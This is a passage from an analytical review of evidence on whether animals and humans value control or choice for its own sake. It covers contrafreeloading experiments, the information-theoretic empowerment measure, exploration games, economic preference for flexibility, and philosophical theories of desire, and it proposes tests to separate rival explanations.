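Conditioned and sensory reinforcement explain these results without assuming any desire for control. A desire for control could also explain them if the rats wanted control only over things that mattered to them, and if the light and sound made that control more obvious. Both assumptions are plausible. Someone can want to choose their food without wanting to choose the colour of their plate, and people respond faster when a flash immediately confirms that their key press has worked. But a pellet that appears after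 every press should already make the rat's control fairly obvious.

The starlings' behavior is also hard to explain by a desire for control. They had equal control over their food under both covers, but they preferred the free food when they could see through the cover, so any desire for control was too weak to outweigh the effort of probing in sand. Bringing hidden food into view could have added to their control under the opaque cover, but a simpler explanation is that they wanted to find out what was there.

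### A test that would separate control from the rest

The main weakness of all these experiments is that free food differs from earned food in several ways besides the work required. Free food lies in a heap, arrives silently and is always in plain sight. To isolate the effect of control, researchers need a yoked condition, in which unearned food arrives in the same way as earned food.

The tester could build a chamber with two sides and leave a full dish of pellets on each, so that the rat is never hungry. On the working side, each press of a lever would produce a pellet, a light and a sound. On the replay side, a machine would deliver pellets with the same light and sound, following a recording of the rat's last session on the working side. The lever there would move normally but do nothing. The tester would confine the rat to each side in turn, then open a door between them and record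 where it went.

Both sides would offer the same food and the same stimulation. The tester could play a faint click half a second before each pellet on both sides, to make the pellets equally predictable. Each pellet should stay in its tray until the rat wants it, because otherwise the working side would have the advantage of delivering food when it is more convenient for the rat. The tester should also swap the sides every few days, and repeat the comparison without the light and sound.

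The amount of practice the rat gets with the lever matters, given what Jensen found. The tester should offer the choice as soon as the rat shows that it understands the lever, for instance by going straight to it when hungry and without a dish, and again after a thousand or more presses. A second group could dig for pellets instead of pressing. For this group, the replay side would have loose material to dig in, and its pellets would drop from above.

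| Explanation | What the rat should do |
|---|---|
| Light and sound | Show no preference, since both sides have them |
| Information | Show no preference once it knows both sides, but return to the lever if its payoff starts to vary |
| Habit or learned value of the lever | Prefer the working side only after long practice |
| Need to forage | Prefer the working side much more when the work is digging |
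| Desire for control | Prefer the working side as soon as it understands the lever, whatever the work and with or without the light and sound |

Twelve rats would be enough to detect a strong preference. If ten or more of them spent most of their time on the working side, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 4% of the time if the rats had no preference. Detecting a weaker preference would require more animals.

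If the rats split their time evenly, the tester would still have to allow for the effort of pressing. McGowan made it increasingly hard for mice to reach various resources, and they accepted the difficulty most readily for a chance to contrafreeload and for items with no food value. Similarly, the tester could add pellets to the replay side until the rat was indifferent. A rat that treats 100 earned pellets as equal to 110 delivered ones values earning them at about 10 pellets, plus enough to offset the effort of pressing. To estimate that effort in pellets, the tester could offer two working sides, one with a stiffer lever, and see how many extra pellets it takes to get the rat to use the stiffer one.

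## Comparing the evidence with empowerment

So far, this report has described the control in each experiment in different terms. Empowerment is a single measure that applies to all of them, whether the subject is a pigeon with two keys or a student with two slot machines. If people and animals want control for its own sake, and empowerment measures the control they want, they should prefer the option with more empowerment when everything else is equal.

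The measure comes from computer science. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) concludes that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as high rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Animals might therefore have a general tendency to follow the rule "everything else being equal, keep your options open," which would help them in dangers that evolution had not specifically prepared them for.

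Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, compare this tendency to pain. A burned animal moves away from fire because the burn hurts, without working out its risk of dying. In the same way, an animal might seek options without working out what it will use them for. Salge and colleagues suggest only that animals act as if they were seeking empowerment, not that they calculate it.

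### How to calculate it

Empowerment is the greatest mutual information an agent could create between its actions and the states that follow:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later state and I is the mutual information between them. "Max" means the highest value of I across all possible mixes of actions, such as pressing the left button 50% or 90% of the time.

With the two buttons and the lamp, someone who always presses left creates no mutual information but could create 0.53 bits by pressing both buttons equally often, so their empowerment is 0.53 bits. A third button that did the same as the left one would leave this unchanged, because Klyubin and colleagues count actions with the same effect as one action. (Instrumental divergence, if averaged over all three buttons, would fall to 0.48 bits.)

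When every action has one certain result, the formula becomes much simpler:

empowerment = log₂(number of different states the agent can reach)

An agent that can reliably reach any of eight states has 3 bits of empowerment, and one that can reach sixteen has 4. When results are uncertain, counting possible states can overstate empowerment. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that empowerment combines the variety of outcomes with their controllability. A machine that gives the same prize whichever button you press provides 0 bits because its outcomes don't vary. One that gives random prizes also provides 0 bits, because your choice of button doesn't affect which prize you get.

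Empowerment also depends on how far ahead one looks. Over the next second, a prisoner can do about as much as anyone else, but over the next hour they can do much less. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for a simulated agent that could move one square or stay put at each step in a 100-square maze. In five steps, the agent could reach 11 squares from the most cramped positions (3.46 bits of empowerment) and 46 from the best connected (5.52 bits). Given enough steps, it can reach every square from anywhere, so all positions have the same empowerment.

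The hardest decision is what counts as a different state. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. The two actions have the same result if the state is just the page you see afterwards, but different results if it also includes the feeling of your hand moving.

They also count only effects that the agent can perceive. In one of their simulations, an agent could push a box around a grid. If the agent could see the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, because it could produce more states that it could tell apart. Being near the box didn't affect its empowerment if it couldn't see the box. So empowerment is narrower than control as defined here, since an agent's actions can make a difference that the agent never notices.

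Empowerment can produce sensible behaviour without any other goal. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top, and used empowerment alone to decide which way to push the cart. This was enough to balance the pole, although engineers normally have to specify that it should stay upright. Seeking empowerment would therefore plausibly be useful to an animal, but the simulation is not evidence that any animal does so.

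### Pictures or rewards

The two-stage choice test in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* shows how much empowerment depends on what counts as a state. Munuera and colleagues did not calculate empowerment, so the values in bits below are new calculations from their published probabilities.

On the free option, people could select either of two pictures. If the state is the picture they end up with, they could reach two states, which gives 1 bit. On the forced option, only one key worked, so they had 0 bits. If the state is instead whether they get a reward, the free option's empowerment depends on how differently the two pictures pay. When one paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, it was

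1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

The forced option still had 0 bits, because people on that route could do nothing to change their chance of a reward.

| Free pictures pay | Empowerment over pictures | Empowerment over rewards | Free option taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 65% |
| 75% and 25% | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 62% |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 66% |

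On average, people liked the free option equally in all three conditions, as they should have if they wanted empowerment over pictures. If they wanted empowerment over rewards, they should have had no preference in the first condition and a strong one in the third.

The second experiment shows how strong the preference for free choice was. People were indifferent between the forced and free options when the forced picture gave a reward 88% of the time and the better free picture did so 75% of the time. If empowerment over pictures made up the difference, people valued 1 bit at 13 rewards per 100 trials. If empowerment over rewards did, they valued 0.19 bits at 13 rewards, so a full bit should be worth about 69. Taking the forced option when rewards were certain would then have meant giving up a full bit, worth about 69 rewards per 100 trials, yet people took it on about a third of trials.

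The averages make control over pictures seem to explain the choices better than it does, because they combine 16 people whose preference fell as the payoffs moved apart with 42 whose preference rose. Someone who cared only about controlling pictures would have shown neither trend. But some of this split comes from the sorting, because the researchers used the same choices to group people and to measure the trends. If people's choices vary slightly at random, dividing them by whether their preference fell will produce one group that falls and another that rises, even if nobody's taste changed.

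Empowerment over pictures predicts people's choices less well in the third experiment, where the computer sometimes swapped the selected picture for the other one. Swaps on 30% of trials cut this empowerment from 1 bit to 0.12 bits. If the preference for the free option had shrunk in proportion, people would have chosen it on about 52% of trials, but they chose it on about 64%, down from 69% without swaps. The condition without swaps always came first, so tiredness may have caused part of this small fall.

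A defender of empowerment could reply that people still controlled where a red mark first appeared. When someone selected a picture, the mark appeared above it for a quarter of a second before sometimes jumping to the other picture. If the state is the mark's first position, the free option gave 1 bit of empowerment whatever the swap rate, while the forced option gave 0 bits because pressing the wrong key there produced no mark.

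This reply works only with a carefully chosen state. If the state also included the feeling of pressing a key, as in the page-turning example, people would have had 1 bit of empowerment on the forced option too, because they could press the wrong key and feel it. The reply also fits badly with Devine and colleagues' finding that participants lost interest in choosing when their choices no longer determined what they got. Participants still knew which option they had picked, so they evidently cared about what happened later.

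Another possible reply is that empowerment only ranks the options. At every swap rate, the free option had more empowerment and people preferred it. But someone who wanted only empowerment should then have taken the free option every time. The defender therefore needs to explain how the preference grows with the number of bits, because otherwise almost any preference above 50% would count as a successful prediction.

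The most promising reply is that people act on their own estimate of their empowerment. Salge and colleagues distinguish this estimate from the true value because an agent may misunderstand how its world works. A person who thought that one picture in ten was swapped would estimate 0.53 bits rather than 0.12. The researchers could test this by asking people how often they expected to get the picture they selected. If the preference weakened more in people who noticed more of the swaps, empowerment would explain the results much better.

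### Options that go unused

An extra option cannot reduce an agent's empowerment if it doesn't change the effects of the other actions, because the formula uses the best mix of actions, and that mix can leave the new one out.

Empowerment counts unused options in full, which fits some of the more puzzling results. Goldsmith's hens preferred two keys to one but mostly pecked the same key once both were lit. People in the picture test kept taking the free option even when its second picture never gave a reward and they hardly ever selected it. Most other explanations of why people and animals like a choice assume that they will use it.

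Empowerment also suggests that each extra option should add less than the one before, since a second option adds 1 bit, a third 0.58 and a fourth 0.42. A second key shifted pigeons' pecking by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the shift is proportional to the number of bits, a third key would add about 0.03, which might explain why researchers have not reliably found that pigeons prefer more keys.

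But if adding options never lowers empowerment, people and animals that avoid choices must avoid them for some other reason. The shoppers offered 24 jams had 4.58 bits of empowerment and those offered 6 had 2.58, yet those who stopped at the larger display were far less likely to buy any. The pigeons also gave up empowerment when they avoided a route with a poor but immediate meal, as did the people who paid a stranger to choose for them.

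The pigeons may not really have had the extra option early in that experiment, when they always pecked the key with the immediate meal. According to Salge and colleagues, the calculation assumes that the agent is free to act in any way, whatever its usual habits. A bird that can't resist immediate food has less control than the formula implies, which might explain the early results. But the pigeons avoided the choice most strongly after that meal had become tiny and they had begun pecking the other key, so they could resist it by then.

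### Having a lever and pressing it

The same feature that explains the unused keys makes contrafreeloading harder to explain. A rat sitting between a lever and a full dish has the same empowerment whether or not it presses the lever, so empowerment alone gives it a reason to stay near the lever but not to press it. Empowerment also doesn't explain why Kavanau's mice kept reversing the lights, since they would have had the same control without touching the switches.

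The rat might press now and then to check that the lever still works. That would be closer to information primacy, the theory that animals work to keep track of food sources, than to empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment is not designed to make an agent explore. An agent that knows little about its surroundings has no reason to learn more if its empowerment is already high.

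This suggests a change to the proposed test, which has a working lever on one side and a replay of the rat's earlier pellet deliveries on the other. The tester should record how much time the rat spends on each side separately from how often it presses the lever. A rat that wants to have control should stay on the working side even if it rarely presses the lever, while a rat that wants to exercise control should also press it.

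Some researchers also use "empowerment" for the exercise of control. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, say that an agent seeking empowerment also varies its actions as much as possible. As evidence, they cite experiments by Rovee-Collier, who tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies as young as three months learned to kick. In experiments of this kind, babies kept going even when they no longer watched the display, apart from a brief glance to check that it had worked, which counts against the idea that they acted only to see something move. Rovee-Collier thought that control itself had become the reward.

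In a more recent version, Sloan and colleagues found that babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, and watched what happened each time. Babies would be expected to do this if they wanted to create mutual information, not just have the means to create it. A baby who kicked all the time would create none, because the mobile would always be moving, whereas a baby who kicked half the time could create up to 1 bit. But a baby who wanted to find out whether kicking moved the mobile would also need to try both. The experimenters could separate these two explanations by testing whether babies keep alternating for days after they have clearly learned the connection.

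Kiefer describes a rival theory, the *maximum occupancy principle*, that would explain why animals press levers. It holds that agents try to take as many different paths through the world as they can, and want food and safety because these let them keep going. A rat would then have reason to press the lever sometimes and eat from the dish at other times, just to do both. The theory does not easily explain why some hens stick to one of two equally good keys. Empowerment explains why those hens want the second key, but not why rats use the lever.

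### Little Alchemy

Researchers have also looked for empowerment in games with many more actions than a laboratory task. In the online game Little Alchemy, players combine elements to create new ones, which they can use in further combinations. Brändle and colleagues (2023) examined which combinations people tried. They measured empowerment, as Yiu and colleagues explain, by whether players made objects useful for creating more objects later. Players appeared to prefer such objects, so Brändle and colleagues concluded that empowerment contributes to how people explore.

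This tests empowerment over many steps, because an element matters for everything it can eventually lead to. People also play the game for fun, and it has no payoffs to equalise. But a player who cares nothing for empowerment would make many of the same moves as one who seeks it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player has 100 elements and can make either of two more. The first would combine successfully with 30 of the 100 and the second with 2, so the first gives the player more options. Combining it with a random element also has a 30% chance of success, compared with 2% for the second, so a player who just likes succeeding should make the first. A player who likes novelty should make it too, because it leads to more elements they haven't seen, and a player who wants to learn the rules of the game can learn more from it.

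Researchers can partly separate these motives by looking at cases where they favor different moves. For instance, one combination might be very likely to work but produce a dead end, while another is less likely to work but would open up many possibilities. A player who often tries the second kind is looking beyond immediate success. They could still be aiming for later successes or discoveries, just as people in the casino experiments may have been planning ahead.

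A stricter test would begin after players had discovered every combination. The researchers could show them the full list and let them choose which elements to keep for another session. With nothing left to discover, novelty and information would give players little reason to prefer the elements that can make the most things. The researchers would also have to ask what players planned to make, because someone who wanted a particular object might keep its ingredients for that purpose rather than to have more options.

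### Exploring an open world

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, recorded 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults playing Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft in which players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. None of the participants had seen the game before. They could play for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal or visible score. On average, the children took over 1,300 actions and the adults over 2,700.

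The researchers measured progress by achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They then compared it with three quantities:

| Quantity | What gives a high score |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Spending time in many different states |
| Information gain | Trying actions one has rarely tried in that state |
| Empowerment | Reaching many states in which different actions reliably have different results |

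Entropy, empowerment and information gain were all associated with more achievements among adults, but only entropy and empowerment were among children. In a preprint with the same title, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had reported a consistent link only for entropy and empowerment, which made empowerment look more distinctive than it does in the published version.

Even the children's results don't favour empowerment over information gain as clearly as they seem to. The researchers calculated a player's empowerment by adding up the values for all the states the player had experienced, but they calculated information gain as an average per action. Total empowerment and the number of achievements both tend to grow the longer someone plays, while average information gain shrinks as the player runs out of new things to try. Two children with the same motives could therefore differ in both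 empowerment and achievements just because one played longer.

Entropy is hard to separate from empowerment for a similar reason. Someone who visits many states has more states to add up when empowerment is calculated, and players who scored high on one measure usually scored high on the other. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide people early on and control may matter more later. But empowerment could also have risen steadily because the score adds up more experience over time.

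The computer players make this problem clearer. The researchers trained 13 programs for a million steps each to seek novelty, and they ended up with more empowerment than the children. None of the programs was seeking empowerment, because the researchers had judged that calculating it during training would take too much computation. A player can evidently gain a lot of empowerment as a side effect of looking for new things. The adults scored higher than all the trained programs on all three quantities, so their results don't distinguish empowerment from the other two either.

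The players also may not have been pursuing anything as general as empowerment. A child who wants meat, then a sword, then some stone will gain empowerment along the way without wanting it. Children often talked to themselves about such goals, saying things such as "I need meat!" Among the ten who talked enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often also reached more achievements in each game (a correlation of 0.80). But ten children are too few to establish much, and confident players may talk more about their plans.

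A better analysis would look at single decisions in which a player could either do something new or move to a state with more known options, and see which the player chose. Researchers would also need to check whether the result depends on how they define a state. Lidayan and colleagues defined it by what players were facing, what they were carrying and whether their health or supplies had just improved. They left out movement, so their measure gave no weight to being able to walk in any direction, even if a player enjoyed it.

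### Choosing between star machines

Yiu and colleagues tested variety and controllability separately. They showed 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults three machines on a screen, each with a small, a medium and a large slot. A narrator put medium-sized stars into the slots. One machine produced stars that matched the slot's size, another produced the same size from every slot, and the third produced random sizes.

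With three slots that reliably give three sizes, the matching machine has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The other two have 0 bits, because the choice of slot makes no difference. (Yiu and colleagues call the machine that always gives the same size "purely controllable", but in the terms used here it is predictable and gives no control over size.)

At the end, the researchers asked people which machine they would keep to "work to make new things" and which they would keep to play with.

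| Machine | Empowerment | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size matches the slot | 1.58 bits | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Always the same size | 0 bits | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Random size | 0 bits | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

Yiu and colleagues report only some of these percentages, and the rest follow from their test statistics. They report that 66.7% of adults would keep the random machine for work, but this can't be right because 75% chose a different machine. The test statistics imply 6.7%.

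The answers about work are what one would expect from people who want to succeed, since a machine that can make several sizes on demand is useful to someone who has to make new things. The question about play is more informative because it gives people no task, and most adults still chose the matching machine. The children showed no preference, although with 80 children the true share choosing that machine could be anywhere from about 22% to 42%.

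Novelty doesn't explain the adults' preference well, because the random machine offered as many sizes and was harder to predict. Information gain doesn't either, because the matching machine's rule was obvious by then, which left people little to learn. So this is the best direct evidence that adults like empowerment when they have no particular use for it.

Expected success could still explain the preference for the matching machine. Before they were asked about play, people had to make stars, hats and light bulbs of particular sizes or brightness. The matching machine was the most useful throughout and sometimes the only one that could reliably do the job. People may have grown fond of it for that reason, or imagined that playing would mean making whatever they liked. They also only said which machine they would keep, and never played with one. The researchers could ask about play first,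 then leave people alone with all three machines and record which they used.

Both children and adults favoured the random machine more when the question was about play than when it was about work. If they wanted empowerment for its own sake, there is no obvious reason for them to want it less in play, when they had no task to distract them. Surprise seems to be part of what people want from a toy. This doesn't rule out a desire for control, since people can enjoy both, but it means that they don't always choose control over surprise.

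Suppose that leaving the star alone counts as an action. The predictable machine then gave 1 bit of empowerment to people who saw it turn every medium star into a large one, because they could have either size. It gave 0 bits to people who saw it give back medium stars. The random machine gave everyone 0.47 bits, because using it sometimes changed the star's size. If people want empowerment, the first group should prefer the predictable machine and the second group the random one. The existing data could also be used to check this, since the first group had 60 adults and 46 children, so there are enough people in each group to compare.

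Yiu and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 66 children and 60 adults. On one machine, the slot determined the star's size while its brightness was random, and the other did the reverse. Each machine had three controllable outcomes, so both had an empowerment of 1.58 bits. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. When asked about making brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness. Since empowerment was equal, people must have been choosing the kind of control that suited the task.

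## Judging whether the preference is a final desire

People kept whichever star machine suited the task they had in mind, as they would a tool. To show that people also want choice or control for its own sake, experimenters usually try to remove any other benefit it could bring.

### The argument by elimination

An experimenter removes every benefit that choosing could bring, finds that people still prefer to choose, and concludes that they want choice for its own sake. Munuera and colleagues reasoned roughly this way when they made the best pictures on both routes worth the same and treated the remaining preference as intrinsic motivation.

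Ruling out rival explanations helps less than one might expect, because it also makes explanations that nobody has thought of more likely. Suppose you start by giving a 20% probability to a final desire for choice, 60% to the known rivals and 20% to something nobody has thought of. If a perfect experiment then rules out all the known rivals, the probability of a final desire rises only to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 50%

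These numbers are invented, but testers do tend to look for the benefits of choosing and overlook the drawbacks of being forced. Mistry and Liljeholm point out in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* that someone who was about to take one picture may be annoyed when the computer assigns the other. People with no choice may also be less attentive, and so get less out of the reward. Annoyance is an unlikely explanation when the assigned picture always brings a reward, since nobody then has much reason to want a different one, but inattention is harder to rule out.

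A bigger problem is that subjects may act as if choosing brings a benefit even after the experimenter has removed it. People may not believe that the payoffs are equal. Even if they do, they may follow a rule they learned when choosing did bring a benefit, just as people flick the light switch during a power cut. Experimenters can check beliefs by asking people to bet on them, but a person can bet correctly and still follow the old rule.

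### The learned-value objection

Even if people valued choosing only for what it brings, they could still prefer it in an experiment where it brings no advantage. By adulthood, they would have made many choices, mostly with better results than when someone else decided. They also tend to like things more after choosing them, an effect that can last for years, according to *Choice enhances touch pleasantness*. So even choosing between equally good things would have seemed to bring better results. An hour of equal rewards in a laboratory would hardly change a value learned over decades.

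This objection predicts most of what the experiments found. If it is right, people should already prefer choosing when the first trial begins, and the preference shouldn't fade in a short session. They should also avoid the kinds of choice that have tended to go badly for them. Everyone already accepts that people and animals learn from rewards, so a sceptic can explain the results without adding a final desire for choice.

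The usual reply is that a desire's origin doesn't settle what it is a desire for. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them. In one of his examples, a man who went to sea to earn a living still craves it after becoming a wealthy banker. In another, a musician who first practised because someone had criticised her playing ends up loving the instrument. Similarly, a good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money.

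The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this might happen. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother usually appears shortly before it gets them. According to the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, the baby will then tend to start wanting her presence for its own sake, whether or not the baby realises that she is the cause. People often make a choice just before they get what they want, so they could come to want choice for its own sake in the same way.

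Allport's examples show that the original motive has gone, but another instrumental motive may have replaced it. The banker may miss the company of a crew, or want to get out of the office. Allport also cites rats that learned a task when hungry and often kept performing it even when full, but this could just be habit.

The psychologist William McDougall raised another problem. If habits turned into motives, the most practised habits should be the strongest motives, but people don't generally walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport conceded the point and limited his theory to skills that people are still perfecting. On this account, a child dresses for its own sake only while learning how, and people stay interested in art and science because nobody ever finishes them.

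Any adult can pick one of two pictures without effort, so by Allport's account picking should have little appeal of its own. But nobody ever gains complete control over their life, so control could keep its appeal. His theory therefore supports a learned desire for control, or for competence, better than a learned desire for the act of choosing.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

One test would be to raise animals so that choosing never brought them better food. Chicks in one group could peck either of two keys for food, with one key giving better food than the other. Chicks in a second group would have the same keys, but each would receive whatever food a partner in the first group had earned, whichever key it pecked. If the second group later preferred the free option in a two-stage choice test, they couldn't have learned that preference by getting better food when they chose.

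The chicks would still choose where to stand and what to look at, so the researchers could remove the benefits of only some choices. The second group might also learn that pecking is pointless, so the researchers should check that both groups learn new tasks equally fast. If the second group had no preference, that would show only that the preference is learned, and a learned desire can still be final.

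Another test would give people long experience of choices that bring smaller rewards than assigned actions, then make the rewards equal. The test would need to be very long. Suppose the learned value of choosing shrinks by a fixed fraction each time choosing brings nothing extra. If it shrinks by 1%, only 5% remains after 300 such choices. If it shrinks by 0.1%, 74% remains, and halving it takes almost 700 choices. So a preference that holds steady for an hour is weak evidence against learned value.

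The experimenter should also tell people how much worse they will do if they choose, and check that they believe it. Someone who wants choice only for its results should lose interest as soon as they believe it won't help. A habit or a learned final desire would persist despite that belief, though either might fade with experience. Fading wouldn't prove that the desire had been instrumental, because final desires can fade too, as when someone falls out of love.

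A third test would make the outcome worthless, as in the experiment where rats kept pressing for a light after the sugar water it signalled had made them sick. Rats could learn that a free route and a forced route both lead to sugar water, then become sick after drinking it somewhere else. Researchers would then offer both routes without sugar water. A rat that wanted to choose only because it expected more sugar water should no longer prefer the free route. If the rat still preferred it, researchers could move the choice to a new place, let the rat discover the new location, and see whether it went there to choose.

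| Source of the preference | Reared where choosing never paid | Believes choosing brings nothing extra | Outcome becomes worthless | Choice moves to a new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting a better outcome | No preference | Preference ends | Preference ends | Follows the choice |
| Habit | No preference | Preference continues | Preference continues | Stays with the old place |
| Learned final desire | No preference | Preference continues | Preference continues | Follows the choice |
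| Unlearned final desire | Preference | Preference continues | Preference continues | Follows the choice |

None of the tests is enough without the others. For instance, a rat that no longer wants sugar water may still prefer to choose because it expects choosing to bring something else it wants.

### Wanting options for ends one doesn't yet have

Economists have studied a subtler instrumental reason for wanting choice. According to Ferreira and colleagues, they normally value a set of options by the best option in it, so a menu of fish and chicken is worth no more than fish alone to someone who prefers fish. In 1979, the economist David Kreps showed how a sensible person could want the longer menu anyway, because they don't know what they will feel like eating. This is called a *preference for flexibility*:

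value of menu = sum over possible moods of (probability of mood × value of best dish in that mood)

Suppose you are equally likely to want fish or chicken tomorrow. The dish you want will be worth 10 to you and the other 4. Either dish alone is worth 7 on average, but a menu with both is worth 10.

You may want flexibility even if your tastes never change, because an option might disappear. Barberà and Grodal analyse this case in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*. For example, if fish is worth 10 to you, going hungry is worth nothing, and fish sells out one day in five, a menu with only fish is worth 8. Adding chicken, which you always like less, raises that to 8.8.

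Kreps's formula is so flexible that it can also describe someone who wants options for their own sake. Imagine a person who always prefers fish, by 10 to 4, but gets 1 extra unit of value from each dish on the menu just because it is there. They value fish alone at 11 and both dishes at 12. The formula gives the same values if we invent three moods for them: an ordinary mood, one in which only fish is worth anything, and one in which only chicken is. With the probabilities already included, the best dishes in these moods add up to

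10 + 1 + 0 = 11 for fish alone

10 + 1 + 1 = 12 for both dishes

People's rankings of menus can't show whether they want an extra option because they might use it or for its own sake. In *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, Nehring allows that such rankings may come from uncertainty about future preferences or from an intrinsic preference for freedom of choice.

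It helps to see what people choose later. Someone who is sometimes in the mood for chicken will sometimes order it, so a person who never does may be in that mood very rarely, or may simply like having the option. In the most extreme condition of the picture test, people knew that the second free picture never paid, and it is hard to imagine a mood in which they would have wanted it. Flexibility therefore poorly explains why they still preferred the free option.

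The philosopher Ian Carter goes further than Kreps. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter 2021), an interview about his work, he says that freedom has *non-specific* value, meaning value beyond that of the particular things one is free to do. One reason might be that freedom is a means to ends we can't yet specify. Similarly, you can be glad to have savings without having anything in mind to buy or being able to list what you might want.

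Carter also allows that freedom may be part of other valuable things as well as a means to them. Pellegrino, in *The importance of liberty is not in its value*, attributes to Carter the stronger claim that freedom has value independently of any consequence, and rejects that claim. Pellegrino holds that freedom only makes valuable actions possible, just as a cinema ticket lets you see a good film without making the film better.

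This dispute is about what freedom is worth, not what people want. A woman who wants more options because they will probably be useful has an instrumental desire, even if she can't say what she will use them for. But an animal that can't foresee its needs might benefit from simply liking to have options, as people like sweet food without thinking about energy. Its desire would be final, even though the usefulness of options explains why it has that desire. Kreps's and Carter's views are therefore both compatible with a final desire for options.

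Someone who wants options only for later use should stop wanting them once they can no longer be used. An experimenter could test for this motive by announcing that the next trial is the last and that every picture gives the same reward. If the preference for choosing then dropped suddenly, that would suggest people had wanted to choose for the sake of later trials.

### What exactly people might want

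Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, gives three reasons why a person might value a choice. The most obvious is that what they choose predicts what they will like. If Scanlon orders his own dinner, he will probably get a meal he enjoys. This *predictive* value depends on how well he chooses and on who else could choose for him, so in an exotic restaurant he might do better to let more knowledgeable friends order.

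Choice can also have *demonstrative* value. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present so that it reflects his feelings and the thought he put into it, even though she would probably prefer one she picked herself. Finally, a choice has *symbolic* value when not having it would mark someone as incompetent. Scanlon might order his own meal in the exotic restaurant just to avoid showing how little he knows about the food.

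Scanlon uses these examples to show that the value of choice isn't always instrumental. The example of the present supports this best. Choosing the present is part of what makes it an expression of his feelings, so his desire to choose is a realizer desire, like the desire to hold back from yelling in order to be civil. The restaurant example supports it less well, since ordering seems to be a means of avoiding embarrassment. But if he wants to be treated as other adults are, being allowed to order may be part of being treated that way.

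Demonstrative value can also be negative. If Scanlon had to decide whether a friend or a stranger got a job, he might prefer that someone else decide, so that nobody would take the result as his judgement of their merits. Some people who pay to avoid a decision may have similar reasons.

Most experiments on choice give people little chance to express themselves, because picking one of two unfamiliar pictures reveals almost nothing about the person choosing. Their preference for the option that lets them choose is therefore unlikely to be a desire for self-expression. People may want to choose much more in everyday life than these experiments suggest, because everyday choices can express more about them.

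A person could want competence without caring much about control. To test for this, an experimenter could offer two machines that each produce any of three colours on demand. One works at the press of a button, and the other requires a difficult throw that the person has practised until they almost never miss. The button gives at least as much control, so someone who prefers to throw probably wants to use a skill.

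To test for self-expression, a tester could let people choose between making a playlist themselves and leaving it to a computer that knows their taste well enough to pick the same songs. Someone who only wants songs they like would be happy to let the computer do it. If people insist on picking the songs mainly when the playlist is a present for a friend, they probably want it to express something about themselves. If they insist just as much when nobody else will hear it, a desire to choose or to be in control is more likely.

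### Two theories of desire

Whether any of these counts as a final desire also depends on what a desire is. According to the *dispositional* theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. On this theory, we can tell what people desire from their behaviour, provided that we know what they believe. If someone knows that choosing gains them nothing but still takes whichever route leads to a choice, they want to choose.

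On Schroeder's *reward* theory, to desire something is for the brain to treat it as a reward, which means using it to drive learning. According to a review of his *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder reasons that if learning theory explains what rewards are, and a reward is something you desire and are given, then learning theory also explains what desires are. The argument works only if "reward" means the same thing to neuroscientists as to everyone else. The theory also implies that a creature that could learn but not move or feel could have desires, which many people find hard to believe.

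The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, calls him "Radioman". The dispositional theory implies that he wants radios to be on, but the reward theory leaves this open, because his brain may not treat a radio being on as a reward.

Munuera and colleagues found that a free-choice bonus explained people's choices better than a simple leaning towards the free option, though some people might have only such a leaning, as Radioman does towards turning on radios. The bonus affects what people learn, so it is very close to what Schroeder means by a reward. The experiment is therefore some evidence of a desire for choice on either theory, though nobody measured the bonus in the brain.

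Brain scans bear more directly on the reward theory, but its defenders disagree about what to look for. In work with Nomy Arpaly, Schroeder identifies desires with the system that registers received reward. Pober identifies them with the system that predicts reward, because a desire has to move us before we get what we want. He imagines Homer, whose mouth waters at a chocolate bar he loved as a child. When Homer eats it, he finds it far too sweet. Pober thinks Homer obviously wanted the bar. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that he wanted the taste he remembered and wrongly expected this bar to provide it.

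The extra activity in the striatum when people learn that they will get to choose looks like expected reward, so it bears more directly on Pober's version. But the activity doesn't show which reward they expect. Pober describes an experiment in which monkeys had to press a lever when a light blinked to get apple juice. Their dopamine neurons responded to the juice at first, but after practice the neurons responded to the light instead. He takes this as a sign that the monkeys wanted the juice and the light merely signalled it. In the same way, the prospect of choosing might activate people's striatum merely because it signals money.

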